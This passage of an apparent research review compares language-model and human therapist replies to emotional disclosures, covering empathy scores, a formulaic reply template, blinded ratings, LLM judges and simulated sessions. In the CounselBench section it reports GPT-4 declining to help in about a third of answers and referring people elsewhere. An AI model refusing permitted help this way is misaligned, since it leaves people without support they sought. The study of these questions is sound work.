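The models' answers scored higher than the therapists' for positive tone in a program that adds up the emotional charge of words. A positive tone is weak evidence of good counselling, since the humanistic therapists in Qiu and Tay's sessions had a lower emotional tone than their clients. Compared with the Reddit members, though, GPT-4-Turbo used slightly fewer positive words and more words about sadness, but hardly any about anger.

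Saha and colleagues also used classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to recognise a quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4-Turbo averaged higher than the members for empathy (0.84 against 0.71), politeness (0.79 against 0.67) and emotional support (0.79 against 0.49). The researchers checked 185 model replies by hand and agreed with 98 per cent of the empathy labels.

A clinical psychologist on the team then rated 100 of the model's replies from 1 to 5, and the results were very different. Factual accuracy averaged 5.00 and potential harm only 1.14, but emotional attunement averaged 1.82 and responsiveness to the person's situation 2.64. No reply scored 4 or higher for attunement. The psychologist criticized replies for using stock phrases, offering generic reassurance and ignoring details of the post. In a separate reading, the researchers found a reply that congratulated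 a user on getting face-picking under control, although the post was about digging out ingrown hairs on the legs.

The empathy classifier was trained on people's reactions to news stories, so it could detect sympathetic wording but not whether that wording suited the post. The psychologist's scores are also limited, because they come from one person, who was an author of the paper and did not rate any replies by Reddit members, which might have scored no better.

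Wang and colleagues had 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists each rate a therapist's answer and a model's answer to each of three questions. At this stage, the raters did not know that models had written some of the answers. They rated how clear, supportive and respectful each answer was, whether it dealt with the question, and how much they liked it overall. The therapists also judged whether each answer was professionally acceptable.

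Users rated all three models above the therapists on every item. The 23 therapists who served as raters also favoured the models on all six of their items, including professional acceptability, though many of these differences would not remain significant under a strict correction for the number of tests. These ratings seem to contradict the psychologist's low marks, but the psychologist judged replies against a clinical standard, while the therapists also had forum answers of uneven quality to compare them with. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Counsel Chat answers may not fully reflect professional standards.

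After rating the answers, participants guessed who had written each one. For a given question, between 45 and 60 per cent identified both authors correctly, compared with 16 per cent expected by chance. Many readers could therefore tell the difference, and those who could didn't rate the models any lower. Even so, about three quarters of users said they would rather take such questions to a human therapist, and 70 per cent of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice a therapy session provides.

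Gemini was the closest of the three models to the therapists in length, vocabulary, tone and ease of reading. Yet users with no experience of therapy rated it lower, relative to the therapists, than they rated ChatGPT. Being closer to therapists in average wording doesn't show that an answer is better for the person who asked. For example, a short, plain answer that treats grief as laziness will score as more therapist-like than a wordy one that identifies the problem correctly.

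### One template for many troubles

Saha and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's replies resembled each other more than the members' did. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing the meanings of its words, and measured its distance from the average reply in the same group. The mean distance was 0.06 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.13 for the members. Word meanings alone don't show how the replies were alike, but a later study examined the function of each phrase.

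Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, defined ten "tactics" for expressing empathy in text. Seven of them turn out to matter for models:

- emotional expression (X), the writer's own reaction, as in "I'm so sorry"
- paraphrasing (P), which is close to a reflection
- validation (V)
- empowerment (E), which includes affirmations but also praise such as "I'm proud of you"
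- reappraisal (R), a new way of seeing the situation
- advice (A)
- information (I)

The other three are questioning, self-disclosure and offers of personal help.

Coders labelled each phrase, merged neighbouring phrases with the same label, and so turned every reply into a string of letters. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would cover as many replies as possible, and as much of each reply as possible. They arrived at this one:

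`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "optional". Under this template, the writer may begin by expressing sympathy, then paraphrases and validates in any order, perhaps adds a reaction or some encouragement, and moves on to advice and information. After that, the reply alternates between comfort and advice. A reply that ends partway through the template also counts if all of it matches the template up to that point.

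An invented answer to the client who keeps putting off ringing her sister fits the whole template:

| Words | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | Emotional expression | `X?` |
| "It sounds as if the silence is weighing on you," | Paraphrasing | `[PV]+` |
| "and it makes sense to feel that way." | Validation | `[PV]+` |
| "You could start with a short text." | Advice | `[AIP]+` |
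| "A text is easier to answer than a missed call." | Information | `[AIP]+` |
| "Six weeks isn't too late to put this right." | Reappraisal | `[VXER]+` |
| "Try noting down what you'd like to say." | Advice | `[AIP]+` |
| "You clearly care about her," | Empowerment | `[VXER]+` |
| "so give yourself time." | Advice | `[AIP]+` |

The string is XPVAIRAEA, and the optional `[XE]?` is unused. A counsellor might instead write, "You miss her, and the longer you leave it the harder it gets to pick up the phone. What do you imagine happening when she picks up?" This paraphrase followed by a question doesn't match, because the template has no place for a question until all its parts are complete.

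In the first of two studies, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered 101 Reddit posts. The researchers told the models to act as peer supporters and write 100 to 150 words, but GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234. The template matched 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies, compared with 40 per cent of the 290 replies written by 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field.

Because the researchers had developed the template on these replies, they tested it again on 1,000 new posts and newer versions of the same models. It matched 60 to 83 per cent of the model replies, but only 6 per cent of the most popular Reddit comments of at least 100 words. The two studies together covered 3,265 model replies and 1,290 human ones. Across both, the template accounted for 81 to 92 per cent of the tactics in the model replies it matched.

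Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling in the second study and was less reliable than human coders at spotting validation and reappraisal. Confusing the two matters little, because the later parts of the template accept either. The human groups are a bigger problem. The psychology graduates wrote as close friends of the person, and the researchers couldn't rule out that a few had used a language model. On Reddit, 68 per cent of the comments included a personal story, and a single "that happened to me too" near the beginning prevents a match. Counsellors seldom tell such stories, so they might match the template more often than Reddit members do, but nobody in either study was writing as a counsellor.

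Comparing one model with 27 people is also uneven, because 27 people will vary more than a single writer. A fairer test of whether models are unusually formulaic would compare each model with one counsellor's replies to a hundred different clients, since experienced counsellors have habits too. Still, six models from three developers followed much the same sequence, so someone who switches to another chatbot may get a very similar reply.

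The template isn't evidence of poor quality either. In the first study, raters gave the model replies between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. Most parts of the template are recognised counselling moves. It differs from a counsellor's practice mainly in using them all at once and in giving advice before finding out more. In the first study, 11 per cent or fewer of each model's replies contained questions. Single replies can't show whether the sequence becomes tiresome when repeated over several turns.

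### Explaining more than asking

Newer models validate and advise just as readily, but some of them ask more. Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, gave 54 messages about mild or moderate everyday difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026. The messages ranged from pure venting to requests for practical help. Two coders with clinical training, who didn't know which model had written which reply, divided the 162 replies into segments according to what each segment did. These are the main categories they agreed on:

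| What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges or validates the experience | 89.5% |
| Suggests ways of handling the emotion | 84.6% |
| Interprets or explains the emotion | 67.3% |
| Suggests practical steps | 49.4% |
| Invites the user to explore or asks a question | 35.2% |
| Names an emotion the user hadn't named | 32.1% |
| Addresses safety | 3.1% |

A reply counts towards a row if even one segment of it fits, so a long reply could appear in nearly every row, and a single question after 300 words of explanation counts as exploration. The figure for safety is low because the researchers deliberately left out suicide, self-harm, psychosis and mania.

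The three models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 invited exploration in about two thirds of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than one in ten; the average across the models implies roughly a third for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude each named new emotions in about 20 per cent of replies, and the average implies that Gemini did so in more than half. The claim that "language models don't ask questions" would therefore be fair for Gemini but wrong for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the oldest of the three, so the gap may reflect its generation as much as its developer.

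These figures describe the models' default behaviour. Notsu and colleagues used no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can place before a conversation) and accessed the models directly rather than through the apps most people use. The messages were synthetic, written by the same three models. Models tend to describe feelings in complete, well-ordered sentences, whereas a distressed person may send "cant do this with her anymore". A message that already names its emotions leaves less for a reply to ask about or label, so replies to real users could be quite different. The coders settled their categories by discussion and didn't calculate how often they agreed independently.

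The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show that 35 per cent is a low rate of exploration for someone answering a single message, or that 67 per cent is a high rate of interpretation. The therapists on Counsel Chat might have had similar rates, particularly when replying to people who had asked for advice.

Notsu and colleagues conclude that the models supplied emotional meaning more often than they drew it out, and that this was more didactic than clinical practice. The two are harder to tell apart than the categories suggest. Suppose a user describes a manager's joke in a meeting and the model replies, "You felt humiliated." The coders would record an emotion that the user hadn't named. If a counsellor said the same words, they would be a complex reflection, which the client could correct with "no, just tired of him". With only one reply to each message, we can't tell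 whether the model would have accepted the correction.

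## How lay readers and clinicians rate the replies

When readers don't know which reply came from a model and which from a professional, they usually rate the model's at least as highly. This was true in Wang and colleagues' study, even though the models' wording was very different from the therapists'. Other studies have found similar results with different raters and different human writers.

### Ratings without names

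*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from professional raters. It pairs 100 questions from Counsel Chat, five on each of 20 topics, with the therapist's answer that had the most upvotes for each question. GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the same questions after being instructed to act as a professional therapist who could reply only once. No answer could exceed 250 words. Five mental health professionals from a pool of 100 rated each answer without being told that some came from models.

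| Measure | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Flagged for medical advice | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

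Specificity is how closely an answer fits the person's situation, and toxicity includes dismissive or stigmatising language. Llama was well ahead on both. GPT-4 and Gemini beat the therapists on overall quality, but their small leads on specificity could be due to chance. Gemini, whose wording Wang and colleagues found closest to that of Counsel Chat's therapists, scored practically the same as the therapists on empathy.

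Lay readers gave a similar verdict in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, though by a smaller margin. A panel of 830 American adults read replies to 18 invented moments from couple therapy, seeing either a therapist's reply or ChatGPT's for each. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with five statements about the reply, such as that it was caring or that a good therapist would say it. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 out of 35 and the therapists 26.1. The paper reports this as a very large standardised effect (1.63), but the difference is about a third of a point per statement.

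The panel then guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written each reply. They correctly identified 56 per cent of the therapists' replies and 51 per cent of ChatGPT's, barely better than chance. Accuracy varied widely between the therapists' replies, with 78 per cent of the panel identifying one correctly and only 33 per cent another. Wang and colleagues' readers, who had read both answers to the same question, did far better than chance. The difference in style is probably harder to notice when readers see one reply at a time.

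*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) tested eight German trainee psychotherapists and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Behavioural activation is a treatment that helps depressed people return to rewarding activities. The trainees and models read ten scenes from therapy, predicted what the patient was thinking and feeling, and wrote what they would say next. Two licensed psychotherapists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The models averaged 4.33 for empathy, compared with 3.14 for the trainees, and 3.78 for the quality of validation, compared with 2.78.

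### The people the models beat

Counsel Chat's therapists write informally. Li and colleagues used the most upvoted answers, but the professionals still rated these 2.60 on average, between "below average" and "acceptable". At least two raters marked the same sentence as toxic 82 times in the 100 answers from therapists and 29 times in the 300 from models. For incorrect sentences, the counts were 75 and 27. Llama did better than these therapists, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with a careful counsellor who had accepted responsibility for the client.

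The trainees in the German study had 90 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire by hand, including 20 multiple-choice questions, and Napiwotzki and colleagues acknowledge that handwriting may have shortened the trainees' answers. When the trainees retook the test after a five-hour workshop and five weeks with the course materials, their empathy score rose to 3.64 while the models' stayed at about 4.35, so the gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.7. With eight trainees, that improvement could be due to chance. The models also had an advantage in the second test because their input included the course materials, which the trainees had to remember.

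Among these studies, *When ELIZA meets therapists* compares ChatGPT with the strongest human replies. Its 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, had a month to write, knew that they were competing with ChatGPT, and voted for the best of one another's replies. ChatGPT also had advantages, because the researchers chose its best reply from several and their prompt explained at length most of the qualities that the panel would score. ChatGPT came out slightly ahead. The narrow margin suggests that better human answers would close much of the gap found on Counsel Chat, though the two studies also differed in their raters, models and scales.

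### Length, warmth and the supposed author

ChatGPT's couple-therapy replies were nearly twice as long as the therapists', and a sentiment program scored them as clearly more positive. Either difference could sway a reader. The researchers tested this only indirectly, using the same program to estimate how empathic, connecting or culturally competent each reply was. ChatGPT scored higher on all three. After the researchers adjusted for length and counts of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, ChatGPT's advantage in empathy fell from 0.75 standard deviations to 0.25, and its lead in connection was no longer reliable either. All these estimates are rough because there were only 36 replies. The researchers adjusted only the program's scores, not the human ratings, so it is unclear how much of the panel's preference came from length.

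The 250-word limit in *CounselBench* only partly controls for length. It rules out the very long answers that models often write, but it allows both an 80-word answer and a 240-word one. Length can't fully explain the scores, though, because all three models had the same limit and Llama still scored a full point higher than the other two.

Readers may also take detail as a sign of care. One Norwegian teenager in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026) preferred an answer because they thought its thorough explanation showed that the writer genuinely wanted to help. It is sensible to infer this from a person's long answer, which takes time and attention to write, but not from ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT can write 300 words as easily as 30.

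The largest gap in the couple-therapy ratings concerned who readers thought had written the reply:

| Actual author | Readers thought a therapist wrote it | Readers thought ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |

Replies that readers attributed to a therapist scored about six points higher than the others, several times the gap between replies that therapists and ChatGPT actually wrote. The researchers suspect a prejudice against machines. But readers rated each reply before guessing its author, so some may have guessed a therapist because they liked the reply. Assigning author labels at random would be a better test of prejudice. ChatGPT's replies scored higher whichever author readers guessed, so these guesses don't explain its lead.

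### What therapists object to

Therapists are more critical when they read an exchange instead of a single answer. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, wrote two scripts of five or six client messages each. In one, a client's parents object to his girlfriend. In the other, a client describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to every message, and so did seven chatbots in their versions of May 2024. Three of the chatbots were general assistants (GPT-4, Gemini and Claude), and the other four were companion or character apps such as Replika. The researchers then coded what each reply did. These are the average counts per therapist or chatbot over both scripts:

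| Move | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Makes a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaches or explains | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Expresses sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Affirms something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassures | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Names the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The differences in sympathy could be due to chance. The chatbots wrote 1,415 words on average and the therapists 393, but the chatbots asked for elaboration about half as often. They also made more suggestions, which is less remarkable because the number of suggestions increased proportionally less than the word count did.

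Some of these differences may favour the chatbots. Affirmation was the move most clearly associated with good sessions in Inaba's text counselling and in the motivational interviews that Apodaca and colleagues studied, but these therapists hardly used it. They may have been terser than usual because they were typing answers to an imaginary client and spent about 20 minutes in total.

The therapists next read six conversations, in which ChatGPT (GPT-4) and the companion apps Pi and Replika each worked through both scripts. They praised the validation and the reflections but complained that the chatbots gave advice before learning enough about the client's situation. One therapist, reading Pi's replies, said it was unclear whether the client had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another, reading Replika's advice, pointed out that in some traditional families the father's word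 is final and trying to reason with him doesn't help. Pi criticised the girlfriend for her anger and told the client that he deserved someone who respected him. A therapist called this unfair to a woman the chatbot knew almost nothing about. Another compared Replika's directive style to that of a trainee who is too eager to help.

The chatbots gave instructions too freely about the girlfriend, but in the suicide script they were not directive enough. Therapists said that in a crisis they become blunt, asking whether the client has a plan and the means to carry it out, and telling the client exactly what to do next. The chatbots only mildly encouraged the client to consider seeking help. This gentle, open manner is closer to a counsellor's usual register, but it was wrong for this situation. Only three of the seven chatbots ever gave an emergency number, and two of those three gave it late.

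Therapists gave ChatGPT the fewest points of the three on the family script, where some found it robotic and long-winded, and the most on the suicide script. Only the suicide script result was statistically reliable.

These readers knew they were judging chatbots, unlike the professionals in *CounselBench*, so the disapproval may partly reflect the label. Chatbots have also changed since May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 usually invited exploration in Notsu and colleagues' tests. Because the scripts were fixed, the client's next message was the same regardless of the reply. The client couldn't give an informative answer to a good question or object to bad advice, so the scripts couldn't show whether the therapists' questions would have helped.

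### What users want

The Norwegian study gives reason to doubt that lay readers are swayed by length and polish while clinicians recognise real quality. Skjuve and colleagues took 36 questions from ung.no, a government service where professionals answer young people's questions, and had GPT-4 answer them with no further instructions. 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 and 31 of the service's own professionals each compared two pairs of answers without being told the source.

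Among the pupils, 52 per cent leaned towards ChatGPT and 19 per cent towards the professionals; the rest were split or had no preference. They rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and more useful, and 43 per cent praised them for concrete advice they could act on, compared with 5 per cent for the professionals' answers. The professionals also leaned towards ChatGPT, by 42 to 35 per cent, but the group was too small for that gap to show a clear preference. They found more faults than the pupils did, but didn't rate their colleagues' answers any higher than ChatGPT's. Almost a quarter called a ChatGPT answer too factual, and some disliked its references to diagnoses.

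The pupils' preference deserves weight, because someone who asks how to get through a presentation without panicking wants a method and may reasonably stop reading a reply that only reflects the fear back. Most of Scholich and colleagues' therapists regarded therapy as "inquiry rather than advice". The evidence for this professional norm is mixed, since suggestions were slightly more common in the better-rated sessions that Inaba analysed. The case for withholding advice is even weaker on a site where nobody can ask a follow-up question. Skjuve and colleagues add that Norwegian rules restrict the individual health advice that ung.no's professionals can give, so the pupils' preference may reflect those rules as much as differences between the writers.

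Preference is limited evidence, though, because the pupils were judging answers to other people's questions and nobody checked whether the advice worked. To protect the participants, the researchers also left out suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse, the subjects on which a pleasing answer is most likely to differ from a safe one. A user who wants to hear that her sister is to blame will probably also rate a reply highly if it agrees with her.

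### Safety flags and hostile questions

*CounselBench* asked its raters to flag advice that only a licensed professional should give. They flagged 14 per cent of Llama's answers, the most of any model, and 17 per cent of the therapists'. Many of these answers recommended a technique such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness. Raters flagged GPT-4 least, partly because it declined to help in about a third of its answers and referred the person to a professional. However, they often marked GPT-4 down as unconstructive or impersonal.

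Li and colleagues then had ten professionals write 120 questions intended to provoke six faults that raters had noticed in the first round. Nine models answered them, and five other professionals shared out the replies and checked each one for the fault in question. These are the results for five of the models:

| Fault | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
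| Suggests specific medication | 0% | 47% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Suggests a therapy technique | 20% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 26% |
| Speculates about symptoms | 45% | 60% | 45% | 37% | 25% |
| Is judgmental | 25% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Is apathetic | 20% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 35% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 35% |

GPT-5, the newest model tested, was more polite than GPT-4 and made fewer assumptions, but it gave much more clinical advice, which a study of tone alone would have missed. Each percentage is based on about 20 replies, so small differences are not meaningful, and no therapist answered these questions for comparison.

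In the first round, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asked how to control anxiety. GPT-4 mentioned a class of antidepressants that doctors often try first and recommended consulting a professional. One rater called this a good suggestion that needed a medical professional, and another said that therapists try not to suggest medication. Both comments are about who should give the advice, and neither rater disputed that it was correct. Their comments leave open whether the advice was harmful.

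Clinicians also disagree about safety more than the averages imply. In *CounselBench*, Li and colleagues report high agreement among their raters, with coefficients of 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and found agreement of only 0.09 to 0.30 on a similar coefficient. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. The material may explain part of the difference between the studies, since it is easier to agree that a curt forum post is worse than a polished answer than to rank four polished answers to a suicidal message. If so, the high agreement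 in *CounselBench* shows that professionals can recognise a poor answer, but it is much weaker evidence that they share a standard for a safe one.

### Language models as judges

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. Li and colleagues had nine models rate the same answers as their human raters, using the same criteria. Most of the models gave much higher scores than the humans did. For overall quality, GPT-4 gave the therapists' answers 4.33, compared with 2.60 from the professionals, and gave Llama's answers the maximum score of 5.

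All nine judges overrated the therapists' answers by more than they overrated any model's, so favouritism towards other models doesn't fully explain their high scores. They seem to have missed what the professionals disliked about the worst answers, which narrowed the gap between their scores for good and bad answers. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) recommends checking a judge's leniency separately from whether it ranks answers in the same order as experts. These judges were too lenient, and their rankings only partly matched the professionals'. All nine put Llama first, as the professionals did, but only four put the therapists clearly last.

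The language models used as judges did worse on safety. The professionals gave the therapists' answers 2.56 for toxicity, while every judge gave them between 1.00 and 1.05, close to the minimum of 1. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to copy out toxic sentences, most found none of those that at least two professionals had marked. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 61 per cent of the factual errors in the therapists' answers and none in the model-written answers, though these contained only 27. On the hostile questions, the best judge had an F1 score of 0.50 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of real faults that a judge catches with the share of the faults it flags that are real.

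Models can match human ratings much more closely when the task is narrower. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people answered the questions for 64 replies and then settled their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers matched the agreed ones with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people's original answers matched each other with a kappa of 0.80. A majority vote of three models did no better than Gemini alone.

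The yes-or-no format can't be the whole reason, because the judges in the hostile-question test also gave yes-or-no answers and had a definition and an example of each fault. Reese and colleagues had tested their questions on sample replies and rewritten those on which people disagreed, and they covered only one condition. Their result supports using a model to check a reply for a known, well-defined danger, but not trusting the same model's score out of five for empathy or overall quality.

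## Comparing whole conversations

Raters who see a single reply can't notice when sound advice comes too early in a conversation or when a sympathetic phrase has been repeated until it grates. Whole conversations show these problems, as well as who does most of the talking and whether the speakers adapt to each other. Researchers are reluctant to give distressed people an untested model as a therapist, so much of this evidence comes from conversations in which another model plays the client, or from replaying a real client's messages to a model that the client never spoke to.

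### Simulated therapy in 2024

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, developed a system called BOLT to compare language models with good and bad human therapy. The human sample was 259 motivational interviewing sessions from public videos, which experts had labelled as high or low quality. They used a language model to detect 13 behaviours in what the therapists said: six kinds of reflection, three kinds of question, problem-solving, planning, normalising (telling clients that their reaction is common) and psychoeducation (explaining a condition or treatment). They applied the same method to responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all instructed to act as a professional therapist. These models either wrote the next reply in a real session or conducted a full session with a simulated client.

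The better human therapists asked more about clients' experiences, reflected emotions more often and did less problem-solving than the weaker ones. They also began reflecting clients' needs about nine turns earlier.

GPT-4's rate of problem-solving was 32 percentage points above the average therapist's, and 27 points above even the low-quality therapists'. When clients shared negative emotions, its rate was 18 points above the average therapist's. GPT-4 also asked about experiences less often, by 14 points. However, all four models reflected more than the average therapist, while the low-quality therapists did not. The differences in timing were smaller. GPT-4 began problem-solving half a turn earlier than the average therapist and planning 2.6 turns earlier, but began normalising one turn later.

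Chiu and colleagues conclude that models often resemble low-quality therapy, but their totals are more mixed. Averaged over frequency, timing and response to the client, GPT-4 was closer to good therapy in 34 per cent of comparisons and closer to poor therapy in 32 per cent, with the rest uncertain. For the larger Llama 2 model, the figures were 38 and 25 per cent. The labels were also unreliable, with an average F1 score of 0.58 for therapists' behaviours. A gap of 32 points would probably remain despite that much mislabelling, but a difference of half a turn may not. BOLT also counts reflections without measuring their quality.

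BOLT's full sessions depend on how well a model can play a client. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 300 real sessions. A model extracted each client's profile, including their problem, symptoms, personality and resistance to the therapist. It then played that client in a new session, with another model as the therapist.

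Clients played by Claude 3 gave replies more than three times as long as the real clients', while those played by GPT-3.5 gave replies a third as long. A therapist model's share of the conversation could therefore depend heavily on which model plays the client. The researchers also calculated language style matching (LSM), which compares how often two speakers use function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. Claude 3's clients scored 0.89 against the people they were imitating, where 1 is a perfect match. But two clients played by Claude 3 scored 0.88 against each other, so they matched each other in style almost as closely as they matched the real clients.

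All the models reproduced clients' problems better than the clients' character traits. Resistance to the therapist was among the traits they reproduced least faithfully. This is a serious weakness in a test of premature advice, because a real client may answer an early suggestion with "I've tried that", and the therapist then has to recover.

### Replaying real sessions

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) compared peer counsellors' and GPT-4's replies to the same real clients. The clients' messages came from 27 public sessions on a text-chat service where peers with 25 to 40 hours of training offer single sessions of CBT. Over 18 months, seven of these peers refined a prompt that told GPT-4 to follow the same manual they used, testing it in 110 sessions about their own problems. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the original clients' messages and had it write a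 new counsellor's side. Three licensed clinical psychologists assessed both versions without being told which was which.

GPT-4 set a clear agenda, kept to CBT and taught useful techniques, such as breathing exercises during panic. But its turns were long, and it tended to summarise everything the client had mentioned, important or not. It proposed solutions without first asking for the client's ideas. One psychologist compared its approach to painting by numbers, which is how trainees start before they learn to depart from the manual.

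The peer counsellors were better than GPT-4 at noticing what mattered. One client with panic attacks mentioned a child and his cultural values. His peer counsellor asked whether the child had arrived recently, and worked out that he had just become a father and felt new expectations. GPT-4 never connected these details. But some peers drifted into small talk, and one took a break to feed a neighbour's dog. When clients mentioned depression or self-harm, GPT-4 ended sessions abruptly, while peers carried on without referring them to a professional.

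One peer's reply shows both the value of a minimal response and the main weakness of replaying transcripts. A client wrote that some training would take three years longer than expected. The peer answered, "Oh wow... 3 years??", and the client explained that this was on top of four years already planned. GPT-4 didn't prompt the client similarly, so the researchers left the explanation out of its session. They couldn't find out what the client would have told GPT-4 instead.

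A replayed client, like the client in Scholich and colleagues' fixed scripts, can't respond to what the model writes, so the criticism that GPT-4 allowed little give-and-take is partly a product of the method. Iftikhar and colleagues reply that the psychologists judged what the counsellor attempted, such as whether it asked what the client thought would help, and a transcript does show that. But Iftikhar and colleagues left out the psychologists' numerical ratings because the sessions weren't truly interactive.

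### What newer models repeat

The shortage of questions has not persisted in every test. Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, tested GPT 5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2 in two ways. First, each model wrote the next turn at successive points in real sessions of CBT and related therapies, always seeing what the clinician had actually said up to then. Second, each model led 40 sessions of its own with a client played by another model. A language model, which agreed with five psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other, labelled the moves. These are the shares of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models:

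| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing a clinician's session | Models leading their own session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for information or detail | 27% | 64% | 46% |
| Reflects, validates or summarises | 57% | 18% | 45% |
| Offers an interpretation | 3% | 2% | 14% |
| Plans a next step | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Teaches or practises a skill | 8% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Explains a condition or method | 5% | 1% | 2% |

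The models asked more questions than the clinicians, whereas GPT-4 in BOLT had asked too few. The models planned next steps only slightly more often than the clinicians did. Planning next steps is a narrower category than BOLT's problem-solving, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much advice-giving has fallen.

The prompt may have caused part of the change. It limited the models to two sentences and one move per turn, told them to explore specifics, and discouraged them from echoing the client's phrases. A clinician could reflect and then ask a question in the same turn, but a model usually had to do one or the other. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models reflected far more under the same instructions when they led the session themselves.

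When a clinician had already started an exercise, the models continued it and taught skills at the human rate. When the models led the session, they almost never started one. Single replies can't show this difference, and a model that looks competent in the middle of a human session may be relying on the clinician's plan. Baldo and colleagues didn't judge whether the clinicians' mix was better, and their clinicians spoke face to face while the models wrote text.

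Excessive advice reappeared in the Japanese counselling sessions described in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where models played both counsellor and client. Experts found that the model counsellors were too directive, were too quick to evaluate the client, and did too little to reflect emotions and unspoken meanings. One GPT version moved quickly to problem-solving and then to ending the session. Claude often drew out clients' strengths but sometimes dominated the exchange with long replies.

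Reflection therefore looks plentiful in BOLT and scarce in the two later studies, while questions went from too few to too many. These differences may come from the prompts and the comparison groups as much as from the models. The 2024 profile of reflection and advice with few questions should not be treated as a fixed property of general-purpose models.

### How much each side talks

Long turns are a more consistent problem. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, compared models with therapists in 45 German sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which helps people make room for painful thoughts while acting on their values. GPT-5.2 picked out emotionally charged moments, and the researchers dropped those where the therapist's reply had fewer than 30 characters. At the remaining 320 points, three models wrote an alternative reply:

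| Writer | Average words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 30 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 44 |

Including the shortest replies would have lowered the therapists' average. The 45 sessions contained roughly 513,000 words in 30,565 turns, or about 17 words per turn for therapists and clients together.

GPT-4.1-mini seems to have matched the therapists' reply length only on average. The therapists' replies varied widely in length, with a standard deviation larger than the average. Because lengths can't fall below zero, this means they wrote many short replies and a few very long ones. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a medium-length reply nearly every time, so a client would get about 33 words whether they needed two words or a careful explanation.

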